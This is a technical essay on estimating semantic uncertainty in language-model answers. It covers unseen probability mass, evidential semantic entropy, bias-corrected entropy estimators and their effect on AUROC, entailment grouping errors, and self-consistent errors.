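When a provider reveals token probabilities, a user can calculate exactly how much of the model's probability belongs to unseen wordings by adding up the sequence probabilities of the sampled wordings and subtracting the total from one. The missing mass, which Good-Turing estimates, is the probability of unseen meanings. The two quantities can differ because an unseen wording may have a meaning that is already in the sample.

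Let A be the set of different wordings in the sample. The two quantities are

$$U_{wording}=1-\sum_{s\in A}p(s),\qquad U_{meaning}=1-\sum_{i\ \text{seen}}p_i$$

The probability p_i covers every wording of meaning i, including those not sampled, and nobody can list them all. The sampled wordings give only a lower bound on p_i, so U_meaning could be anywhere from 0 to U_wording.

Suppose a model always answers in a full sentence that the library opened in 1911. If the sentence has 14 places where either of two words is equally likely, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible wordings. Ten different wordings together have 0.0006 of the probability, so U_wording is 0.9994, although U_meaning is 0. If the model instead answers with just a year, each year has one wording and the two quantities are equal.

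Machine translation shows how much probability unseen wordings can hold. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and either German, Sinhala or Nepali. On sentences similar to the training data, the sampled translations held between 16% and 58% of the model's probability on average, depending on the language pair and direction. On less familiar text in Sinhala and Nepali, they held less than 1%. The source sentence largely fixes the meaning, so many of the missing translations were probably rewordings, though a weak model may also be unsure what the sentence means.

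U_wording can also change when the meaning probabilities do not. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assesses a patient and assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". A reworded prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing, and their total probability stays at 0.60. But if a sample contains only "urgent review", U_wording is 0.55 with the original prompt and 0.80 with the reworded one.

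### Getting the sum right

Even U_wording is easy to miscalculate. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, use the example of a model that answers "vatican" or "vatican city". The token "vatican" has probability 0.8. After it, the model stops with probability 0.6 and adds "city" with probability 0.4. The two complete answers have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, so U_wording is 0.2.

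A program that ignores the end-of-answer token would assign 0.8 to "vatican", the total probability of all answers that start with that word. The two answers would then add up to 1.12, leaving −0.12 for everything else. Length normalisation also makes the sum invalid. Without the end token, the geometric means are 0.8 and 0.57, which add up to 1.37.

The researchers tested U_wording alone as an uncertainty score for Falcon-40B-Instruct on 500 TriviaQA questions, asking for either a brief answer or a full sentence. They report that it detected wrong answers about as well as entropy over wordings, and worked about as well with one answer as with more. A version with length normalisation and no end token performed worst of the methods they compared, and became much worse as the number of answers grew.

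### The objection to rescaling

Weighted semantic entropy discards U_wording when it rescales the class probabilities to sum to one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026), a method that groups answers without an entailment model, still does this. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) object that a larger unseen part indicates more uncertainty, so a score should account for it.

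The paper illustrates the objection with two cases in which the unseen probability is 0.2 and 0.6. Semantic entropy is the same in both, while the paper's measure, EVSE, gives 1.83 and 2.20 bits (a bit is 0.693 nats). The following probabilities reproduce these values. Suppose the sampled answers to the library question are "1911", "1908", "the 1900s" and "1926", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the first case and half as much in the second. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both cases, so the semantic entropy is 1.55 bits. The paper's table prints this as 2, which is correct only as a rounding to the nearest whole number, since an entropy of exactly 2 bits would require the four classes to be equally likely.

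EVSE uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. The possibilities here are the four observed meanings and a fifth that stands for anything unseen. EVSE assigns U_wording to the whole set of five. It also allows for vague answers. "1908" implies "the 1900s" but not the reverse, so someone who answers "the 1900s" might mean 1908. EVSE therefore assigns the probability of "the 1900s" to the set containing both meanings.

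To get an ordinary distribution, EVSE then divides the probability of each set evenly among its members:

$$P(c)=\sum_{B\ni c}\frac{m(B)}{|B|}$$

Here m(B) is the probability assigned to set B, and |B| is the number of possibilities in it. The result is called the pignistic probability, and EVSE is its entropy.

| Meaning | Assigned, unseen 0.2 | After division | Assigned, unseen 0.6 | After division |
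|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1908 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.195 |
| The 1900s | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| 1926 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Anything unseen | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.55 (rescaled) | 1.83 | 1.55 (rescaled) | 2.20 |

For example, when the unseen probability is 0.2, each of the five possibilities receives 0.04. Half of the 0.10 assigned to "the 1900s" also goes to 1908.

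### What an even division assumes

The sequence probabilities do not show what the unseen wordings mean, so any rule for dividing U_wording is a guess. The next table gives the entropy in bits under several possible rules for the same two cases. Every row except EVSE treats "the 1900s" as a separate meaning.

| What the unseen wordings mean | Unseen 0.2 | Unseen 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All mean 1911 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
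| Observed meanings, in proportion (rescaling) | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Even division (EVSE) | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| One new meaning | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| A thousand equally likely new meanings | 3.95 | 7.57 |

Rescaling also relies on the guess that the unseen wordings have the same mix of meanings as the observed ones. If the unseen wordings all mean 1911, the case with more unseen probability is the less uncertain one. Treating everything unseen as a single new meaning also reverses the order, because that meaning then holds most of the probability. Dividing the unseen probability evenly makes the score rise with U_wording in this example, as the objection requires.

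EVSE gives at least half of the unseen probability to meanings already in the sample. With k observed classes, unseen meanings receive only 1/(k + 1) of U_wording, which is half when all the answers agree and a sixth when there are five classes. This share falls as the answers become more varied, whereas Good-Turing's estimate of the missing mass rises, from 0 for five identical answers to 1 for five different ones. EVSE also cannot exceed log₂(k + 1), which is at most 2.58 bits for five answers, so it cannot remove the downward bias for a model with many possible meanings.

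Another option is to leave U_wording undivided. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune five versions of a model and calculate lower and upper bounds on each meaning's probability. The upper bound includes all the unseen probability, as if every unseen wording had that meaning. The system answers only if one meaning's lower bound is above every other meaning's upper bound and is at least as large as the unseen probability.

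With a single version and the library probabilities, the lower bound for 1911 is 0.5 when U_wording is 0.2. The other meanings have upper bounds of 0.3, so the system answers. When U_wording is 0.6, the lower bound for 1911 is 0.25 and the probabilities of other meanings could be as high as 0.65, so the system doesn't answer. Manchingal and colleagues found that ignoring the unseen probability made the system answer more CoQA questions, but less accurately. Their rule is cautious and can never choose an answer if the unseen probability is above one half.

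### Results on short answers

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on five base models and five instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets (Natural Questions, SQuAD, SVAMP and TriviaQA) and sampled five short answers per question. The next table averages the published AUROCs over all 40 combinations of model and dataset.

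| Score | Average AUROC | Combinations in which EVSE was higher |
|---|---|---|
| EVSE | 0.793 | |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.781 | 33 |
| Weighted semantic entropy | 0.775 | 37 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.768 | 39 |
| U_wording alone | 0.756 | 33 |

The gain over weighted semantic entropy is small but consistent, averaging 0.018. Most individual AUROCs have confidence intervals of ±0.02 to ±0.04, so few of the 40 differences would be convincing alone. The paper reports that EVSE's win rate against every baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.01). But its binomial test treats the model-dataset combinations as independent, even though the ten models come from only three families and share four datasets. Among instruction-tuned models, EVSE's lead over kernel language entropy was not significant.

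U_wording alone performed worse than semantic entropy on average, so combining it with the observed classes seems to add information that neither has separately. U_wording was almost as good as weighted semantic entropy for the base models (0.780 compared with 0.782), but clearly worse for the instruction-tuned models (0.731 compared with 0.767). One possible reason is that instruction-tuned models vary their wording more, which would make unseen wordings a poorer guide to unseen meanings.

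EVSE can also rank questions on which all five answers agree. Asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, Falcon-40B-Instruct wrongly answered Charles Dickens every time, with a U_wording of 0.202. Asked for the astronomical term for reflective ability, it correctly answered albedo every time, with a U_wording of 0.099. Semantic entropy was zero for both. EVSE assigns half of the unseen probability to a possible second meaning, so it was 0.47 bits for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one. The unseen wordings might all have been other ways of writing "Charles Dickens". The model's true semantic entropy would then be zero, but the higher score would still be useful.

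The paper also reports that, in tests of two models on TriviaQA, EVSE held up better than the other entropy-based scores with fewer answers. As with the Bayesian estimator, much of the advantage with very few answers could come from the token probabilities.

EVSE also uses its own grouping procedure, but this probably explains little of the gain. On TriviaQA, EVSE's procedure put an average of 0.002 to 0.004 pairs per question in the same class without mutual entailment, compared with 0.006 to 0.012 for the standard procedure.

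### Longer answers

The gain may not carry over to longer answers. If a model writes 20 tokens with an average probability of about 0.8 each, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.01. Five different answers like this would leave about 0.94 of the probability unseen, even if they all mean the same thing.

As U_wording approaches one, even division makes all k + 1 possibilities equally likely, and EVSE approaches log₂(k + 1). EVSE then depends almost entirely on the number of observed classes, and McCabe and colleagues could not distinguish that number's detection performance from that of plug-in entropy. Five long answers that all agree would score close to 1 bit. A model that chooses evenly between two one-word answers would also score 1 bit if both appeared in the sample, even though this model is far less certain. Among unanimous samples, the ranking would depend on small differences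 in U_wording, which partly reflect length.

This can happen even with short answers. When asked which mountain's peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth, Falcon-40B-Instruct had a U_wording of 0.998. Its EVSE was 2.58 bits, the maximum for five answers.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that long answers would inflate the score, and they tested EVSE only on short ones. EVSE cannot use length normalisation, the usual remedy, because the probabilities would no longer add up to one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, but its score does not need the total probability of the unseen wordings.

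### Truncated sampling

U_wording also depends on which distribution the program uses. The EVSE experiments used the same limits as Farquhar and colleagues: the 50 most likely tokens (top-k sampling) and 90% of the probability (nucleus sampling). Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, write the probability of a remaining token as

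$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)}{Z}$$

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that remain. Multiplying these values along an answer gives its probability under truncated sampling.

Suppose a model gives 1911 a probability of 0.85, 1908 0.07, and all other years 0.08 in total. If each year is one token and nucleus sampling keeps only 1911 and 1908, their combined probability Z is 0.92. Once both have appeared, U_wording is 0 under the truncated distribution and 0.08 under the original one. More sampling cannot reduce the 0.08, because the sampler never produces the other years.

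The difference grows with length. If nucleus sampling removes 10% of the probability at every step, the answers it can produce hold 0.59 of the original probability after five tokens and 0.12 after twenty. A program that uses the original probabilities would then report a U_wording of at least 0.88 for twenty-token answers, no matter how many it sampled.

Using the truncated probabilities avoids this problem but hides some real uncertainty. If 1911 had a probability of 0.93, nucleus sampling would remove every other year, and both U_wording and EVSE would be zero. All questions with one answer above 0.9 would tie, although the original probabilities could still rank them.

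The choice can come down to one setting in the code. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, "scores" contains processed values and "logits" contains unprocessed values (*Transformers documentation*). The processing includes temperature and top-k and nucleus truncation, according to *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum. Two programs could therefore draw the same answers from the same model and report different values of U_wording.

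## Why a more accurate entropy may not find more errors

In the studies by Pan and colleagues and McCabe and colleagues, SHADE and Chao-Shen estimated entropy more accurately from ten answers but were not clearly better than plug-in entropy at detecting wrong answers. This is possible because AUROC does not measure how accurate the entropies are.

The argument for expecting little from a bias correction has four premises:

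1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.
2. A count-only estimator uses nothing but the class sizes. If every question gets the same number of answers, two questions with the same class sizes always get the same score.
3. A correction can therefore change the AUROC only by reordering the possible lists of class sizes, or by creating or breaking ties between them.
4. Reordering raises the AUROC only if it moves the lists with higher error rates upward, and a lower bias does not guarantee this.

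A correction can therefore remove most of the bias without helping to detect any more errors. It is easy to check how much the correction changes the order, because a small sample has few possible patterns (lists of class sizes).

### Seven patterns for five answers

Five answers can form only seven patterns of class sizes. The next table gives the entropy of each pattern, in nats, under five of the count-only formulas. When all five answers are different, the Chao-Shen value uses a workaround that counts four singletons instead of five.

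| Class sizes | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Chao-Wang-Jost | Refined digamma | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 3.49 |

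With five answers per question, Miller-Madow and Chao-Wang-Jost rank the seven patterns in the same order as the plug-in estimate, so all three have exactly the same AUROC on any set of questions, even though Chao-Wang-Jost raises the highest entropy by 1.3 nats. The refined digamma estimate reverses one pair, ranking 3, 1, 1 above 2, 2, 1. Chao-Shen reverses that pair too and also ranks 4, 1 above 3, 2.

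Ten answers can form 42 patterns, which leaves more pairs that the estimators could rank differently, but Miller-Madow still reverses only 5 of the 861 pairs and breaks three exact ties. One reversed pair is (6, 4) and (8, 1, 1). Their plug-in entropies are 0.67 and 0.64, and Miller-Madow changes them to 0.72 and 0.74 because it adds more to the pattern with a third class. Chao-Shen reverses the same pair by a wider margin, with 0.68 and 1.00.

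### Which order should predict errors better

Suppose the plug-in estimate ranks pattern b just above pattern a, and a correction reverses them. Let w_a be the share of wrongly answered questions that have pattern a, and r_a the share of correctly answered ones, with w_b and r_b defined in the same way. The reversal changes the AUROC by

$$\Delta = w_a r_b - w_b r_a$$

The change is positive only if w_a/r_a is larger than w_b/r_b, which means the model is wrong more often on questions with pattern a than on questions with pattern b.

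Suppose the pattern 4, 1 accounts for 15% of the wrongly answered questions and 10% of the correctly answered ones, and the pattern 3, 2 accounts for 10% and 5%. Ranking 4, 1 above 3, 2, as Chao-Shen does, would then lower the AUROC by 0.0025 (0.15 × 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10 = −0.0025). Each change is a difference between two products of small shares, so even a reversal that improves the AUROC usually adds only a few thousandths.

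The plug-in order may predict errors better for both of the pairs that Chao-Shen reverses. Researchers draw the answer under test at a low temperature, so it usually has the model's most likely meaning. If the probability of that meaning is a good guide to its chance of being right, the size of the largest class matters most. The largest class has four answers in 4, 1 and three in 3, 2, so 4, 1 should go with fewer errors. The same reasoning favours 3, 1, 1 over 2, 2, 1. Grouping errors are also likely to produce singletons, since an entailment model that misses one odd wording turns five matching answers into 4, 1.

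On the other hand, a singleton suggests that the sample missed other meanings, and a model that is guessing may produce a different stray answer each time. A 3, 2 split could come from a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two. If that happens often enough, Chao-Shen's order would be better. AUROCs for whole scores do not show which order is better, because they combine the effects of all the patterns.

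A few hundred marked questions would be enough to test this directly. A researcher could calculate the error rate for each pattern and rank the patterns by it. On those questions, no count-only score could have a higher AUROC than this ranking. The ranking's AUROC on a second set of questions would then give a rough upper limit for any correction. If the plug-in estimate's AUROC were already close to that limit, a better entropy formula could add almost nothing.

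### Questions on which every answer agrees

A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a true entropy of 0.33 nats. All the answers agree in 59% of samples of five and 35% of samples of ten. When they all agree, the plug-in, Miller-Madow, Chao-Shen and SENECA estimates are zero. The refined digamma estimate is 0.21 for every question with five identical answers, so these questions remain tied.

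A Bayesian estimate with a fixed prior has the same limitation, because it gives every unanimous sample the same positive entropy. A prior fitted to other questions can add information about how to order the patterns, but an estimate that uses only that prior and the class sizes still cannot separate two questions from the same dataset if both have unanimous answers. Separating them requires information specific to each question, such as the sequence probabilities or the strength of entailment between the answers.

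The possible gain from separating these questions is much larger than the gain from reordering patterns. Let u_w be the share of wrongly answered questions with unanimous samples, u_r the share of correctly answered ones, and A the AUROC of the extra information among unanimous questions alone. Tied pairs count as half, so breaking the ties changes the overall AUROC by

$$u_w\,u_r\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

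If 25% of the wrongly answered questions and 60% of the correct ones are unanimous, and A is only 0.65, the gain is 0.0225. That is nine times the change in the Chao-Shen example, and in the opposite direction. The gain should be larger with fewer answers per question, because more samples are unanimous. With a single answer, every sample is unanimous, so the AUROC depends entirely on the extra information.

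### Comparing the studies

If this reasoning is right, most of the improvement in published comparisons should come from added information and little from bias correction. The next table gives one AUROC difference from each of five studies.

| Study | Comparison | Information beyond class sizes | Answers | AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and Huang | Best and worst of five count-only corrections | None | 10 | At most about 0.00055 |
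| Ciosek and colleagues | Bayesian estimate and plug-in | Sequence probabilities, prior from other questions | 5 | 0.016 |
| Sun and colleagues | Bayesian estimate and ordinary semantic entropy, one model and dataset | Sequence probabilities | 5 | 0.019 |
| Pan and colleagues | SHADE and plug-in | Entailment strengths | 5 | 0.023 |
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | EVSE and discrete semantic entropy | Sequence probabilities | 5 | 0.025 |

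Each difference in the last four rows is at least 29 times as large as the one in the first. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first row shows how far the corrections differ from one another, not how far they are above the plug-in estimate. McCabe and Huang plotted that margin but gave no number. The studies also used different models, questions and marking methods.

McCabe and Huang's comparison of two corrections tests the idea more directly. In their simulations with 20 to 50 equally likely classes, James-Stein had an average error of 1.35 nats, almost three times SENECA's 0.49. Yet the two were practically equal at detecting wrong answers, differing by no more than 0.00055. The contrast would be smaller if most of the questions had few possible meanings, since both methods then have errors of about 0.25 nats.

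All five corrections in the table's first row had higher combined AUROCs than the plug-in estimate. McCabe and Huang conclude that the alternative estimators improve the measurement of a model's uncertainty, but a higher AUROC shows only that the ranking improved. Shared reversals of the plug-in order, such as ranking 8, 1, 1 above 6, 4, could give all the corrections a small advantage whether or not their entropies were accurate. McCabe and Huang acknowledge elsewhere that detection is a ranking task and does not strictly test entropy estimation, and they note that the highest-ranked score was an estimate of the number of meanings.

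That score was the spectral count, which also did well in the comparison by McCabe and colleagues, as did entropy over wordings. Both scores use added information but don't correct for bias. Chao-Shen corrects for bias without added information, and in that comparison it was indistinguishable from the plug-in estimate.

Results for different numbers of answers fit the same explanation. The next table shows the AUROCs that Ciosek and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA.

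| Answers | Bayesian | Plug-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.699 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.795 | 0.782 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.007 |

With one sampled answer, the whole difference between the two methods comes from the sequence probability. The narrowing of that difference with more answers is weaker evidence, because unanimous samples become less common and the bias of the plug-in estimate also shrinks, and either could explain it.

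### Results that do not fit

SHADE is the clearest exception. It uses entailment strengths at every sample size, but with ten answers its average AUROC was 0.011 lower than plug-in entropy's. The average covers eight comparisons, from four datasets and two ways of labelling errors. Two-thirds of the deficit comes from HotpotQA with sequence-level labels, where SHADE scored 0.725 and plug-in entropy 0.784. SHADE's AUROC in that comparison rose from 0.698 with five answers to 0.772 with eight, then fell to 0.725 with ten, so much of the deficit may be noise. With five answers, SHADE was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons.

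Even if the deficit is mostly noise, the result shows that extra information does not always help. Entailment strengths partly reflect how the answers are worded, so a score that gives them too much weight could spoil a correct ranking based on class sizes. With ten answers there are fewer ties to break, so such mistakes would matter more.

Weighted semantic entropy is another apparent exception. It uses sequence probabilities, but it ranked no higher than the plug-in estimate in the comparison by McCabe and colleagues. This is because it rescales the probabilities, which discards the information that could distinguish between questions whose sampled answers all agree.

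### The experiment that would decide it

None of the differences in the table's last four rows isolates the effect of added information, because SHADE, EVSE and the Bayesian estimators all change the entropy formula as well. Ciosek and colleagues call the use of sequence probabilities "key to obtaining good empirical results", but they do not report results for their estimator without these probabilities.

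A decisive experiment would vary the two changes separately, using the same answers, classes and error labels for four scores:

- plug-in entropy
- a corrected entropy that uses only the class sizes, such as SENECA
- plug-in entropy, with sequence probabilities used only to order tied questions
- the corrected entropy, with ties ordered in the same way

If added information explains the gains, the third score should be clearly better than the first, and the second should be nearly the same as the first. If removing bias matters, the second should be clearly better than the first, and the fourth better than the third. Reporting the AUROC separately for unanimous samples would show whether the added information helps mainly by breaking ties.

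For the Bayesian estimator, the matching test would be to remove the lower bounds on the meaning probabilities but keep the learned prior, and then to remove the prior but keep the bounds. This would need little new computation, because Ciosek and colleagues could reuse the answers they already generated.

### When accuracy does matter

The argument above applies to ranking questions that all received the same number of answers. Many practical systems instead compare each entropy with a threshold, so its size matters. Pan and colleagues describe SHADE's output as suitable for thresholding, and McCabe and colleagues say a reason to estimate uncertainty is abstention, where a system declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Both papers evaluate detection by AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how well any particular threshold would work.

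The developer in the earlier example cut the sample from a hundred answers to ten but kept a threshold of 2.0 nats. With ten answers from the ten-meaning model, the plug-in estimate exceeds this threshold in only 13% of samples, while the refined digamma estimate exceeds it in 78%. The refined estimate averages 2.19 nats with five answers, 2.31 with ten and about 2.30 with a hundred, so the same threshold remains usable at all three sample sizes. If the model has only five equally likely meanings, neither estimate ever exceeds 2.0 nats with ten answers.

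The developer could also keep the plug-in estimate and lower the threshold. A threshold of 1.62 nats would flag 80% of the ten-answer samples from the ten-meaning model and still none from the five-meaning one. This is slightly better than the correction. A correction is therefore most useful when the developer cannot choose a new threshold, for example because there are no suitable questions to test it on.

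Moving a threshold from one model to another is harder, because the bias depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its entropy. Suppose a second model gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 25 rare answers. Its true entropy is ln 10, the same as for the model with ten equally likely meanings. With ten sampled answers, the plug-in estimate averages 1.41 nats for the second model and 1.77 for the first. The refined digamma estimate raises these averages to 1.99 and 2.31. Both are closer to the true value of 2.30, but the difference between them falls only from 0.36 to 0.32, so a single threshold would still work differently for the two models.

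Bias can also affect the ranking if the number of answers varies between questions. When a system draws five answers to a question with ten equally likely meanings, the plug-in estimate averages 1.35 nats. When it draws ten answers to a question with five equally likely meanings, the estimate averages 1.38 nats. The less uncertain question tends to rank slightly higher, although its true entropy is 0.69 nats lower. The refined digamma estimates average 2.19 and 1.66 nats, which restores the correct order.

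Adaptive sampling deliberately draws more answers for some questions than for others, and the effect on the ranking depends on the stopping rule. A rule that draws more answers when the model seems uncertain raises the plug-in estimates for those questions and may help to separate them from the rest. A rule that draws more when the answers agree has the opposite effect. Some of the Bayesian estimator's advantage in the adaptive experiments by Ciosek and colleagues could therefore come from its smaller bias, and fixed-budget comparisons would not show that part of the advantage.

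Finally, some uses depend on the actual value of the entropy. A user may want to convert it into an effective number of meanings, report it, or compare it with a published value based on a larger sample. Other methods subtract one entropy from another to separate different sources of uncertainty, and the biases cancel only if they are equal. McCabe and Huang suggest that SENECA could complement methods that measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge, by improving the estimate of the uncertainty in the model's answers.

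A user who wants the probability that an answer is wrong may not need an accurate entropy. With enough marked questions from the same model, sampling settings and type of task, the observed error rate for each pattern estimates that probability directly. The result is the same whether the user labels each pattern with its plug-in entropy or a corrected one, as long as every pattern has a different label.

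## When the true entropy itself misleads

Even an exact entropy over meaning classes, calculated from unlimited samples, can mislead if the program sorts answers into the wrong classes, the model always gives the same wrong answer, or the question has many right answers. A bias correction solves none of these problems and often makes them worse.

### False splits and false merges

Suppose ten answers all say that the library opened in 1911, each worded differently. The true entropy is zero. If the entailment model fails to match one wording with the rest, the sample seems to contain a second meaning. The next table gives the estimates in nats.

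| Grouping of the ten answers | Class sizes | Plug-in | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One wording split off | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Two wordings split off separately | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Two wordings split off as a pair | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Chao-Shen treats each false singleton as evidence of further unseen meanings. With two false singletons, its estimate is well above 0.69, the entropy of an even choice between two meanings, even though the model has only one meaning. If the two stray wordings match each other, the sample has no singletons and the correction adds just 0.04. Microbial ecologists have a similar problem, because a misread DNA sequence can look like a new species that appeared once.

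False merges lower the entropy, and the correction can exaggerate this error too. If the entailment model wrongly merges two of the years that appear once in the running sample, the plug-in estimate falls from 1.61 to 1.47 nats, while Chao-Shen falls from 2.18 to 1.80.

McCabe and colleagues tested several grouping methods on the POTATO questions, using 100 answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One person had sorted the answers by hand. When all the answers to a question meant the same thing, the entailment model agreed with the annotator on 89% of pairs and wrongly split the other 11%. Wrongly separating about six answers in a hundred from the rest would be enough to cause that many false splits. If these stray answers were equally common on every question, almost half of all ten-answer samples with a single meaning would contain at least one.

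The other methods did no better on these questions. When GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, also judged them, it agreed with the annotator on 80% of pairs. Methods that group answers by the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) agreed on 60% to 80%.

Drawing more answers does not remove this error. If a hundred answers share one meaning but six of them are false singletons, the plug-in entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as for ten such answers with one false singleton.

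Some splits come from the two-way entailment rule itself. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three pairs of answers that the rule separates. In one pair, both answers say that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but only one adds "in the body". In another, one answer says that mammals have "hair or fur" and the other mentions only hair, with humans and dogs as examples. The first answer in that pair does not strictly imply the second. The classifier may have applied the rule correctly, but the rule is too strict for the question.

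Grewal and colleagues replaced the classes with the average similarity between the answers' embeddings. They compared the two scores on Natural Questions, each at its best threshold, using five answers per question. Semantic entropy accepted 56% to 67% of the right answers, depending on the model, and the embedding score accepted 74% to 78%. They take this as a sign that semantic entropy overstates uncertainty. However, the embedding score also accepted more of the wrong answers, 22% to 33% compared with 17% to 23%, so much of the difference comes from a more lenient threshold. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was only 3 to 7 percentage points larger with the embedding score.

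### The same wrong answer every time

If a model has learned that the library opened in 1908 and always says so, its entropy is zero no matter how many answers the user draws. An uncertain model can also give a unanimous sample by chance, but its true entropy is above zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's best guess is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total errors. Self-consistent errors would probably be less common at a temperature of 1, where answers vary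 more.

In tests on four models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and is scored as less uncertain whenever the samples for the right answer vary in meaning.

The AUROC for all errors is an average of the AUROCs for the two types of error, weighted by how common each type is. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC is 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. If self-consistent errors rose from 10% to 40% of all errors, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.71.

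*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) gives an estimate of how common these errors are. When LLaMA3-8B answered each SQuAD question ten times, all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share for which all ten outputs had the same meaning may be higher, since this count seems to require the same wording.

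The share also depends on the questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which models can learn from their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on this dataset for semantic entropy from five answers, with an average entropy of 0.115 nats for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. But Park and Cho reported 0.88 on the same dataset with 16 ordinary samples from a different model, so the method does not always fail on TruthfulQA.

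*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) suggests why size might matter. It examines errors in which the model gave the possible first tokens of the right answer a total probability of at least 0.2 but chose a different token. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion in Qwen models trained to follow instructions, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama models. In base models, which lack that training, it stayed near 0.30.

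Most of these errors would still produce varied samples. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.57, ten answers sampled at temperature 1 all begin with it only 0.4% of the time. At 0.8, the highest probability possible in this group, they do so 11% of the time. The results show that larger instruction-tuned models put more probability on some wrong answers, but few of these errors would have zero entropy.

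A model can also keep getting a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer each time. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with about ten rewordings of each question and with different instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 36% stayed wrong under every condition. This share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", partly because a single expression of uncertainty moved a question into another category.

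Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change arbitrarily. A persistent error can be a different wrong answer each time, and a self-consistent error may disappear when the user rewords the question, so neither the 36% nor the 4% measures how often wrong answers have zero entropy.

### Comparing answers across models

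Another model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use this kind of disagreement as a score. They add a model's own variability to a measure of how much it disagrees with other models. With s for the average similarity between two sets of answers, the sum is

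$$(1-s_{own})+(s_{own}-s_{cross})=1-s_{cross}$$

The model's similarity to itself cancels out, so the total is the average difference between its answers and those of the other models. Suppose a model always answers 1908, and four others always answer 1908, 1911, 1911 and 1920, respectively. If the similarity s is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the total is 0.75, although the first model's entropy is zero.

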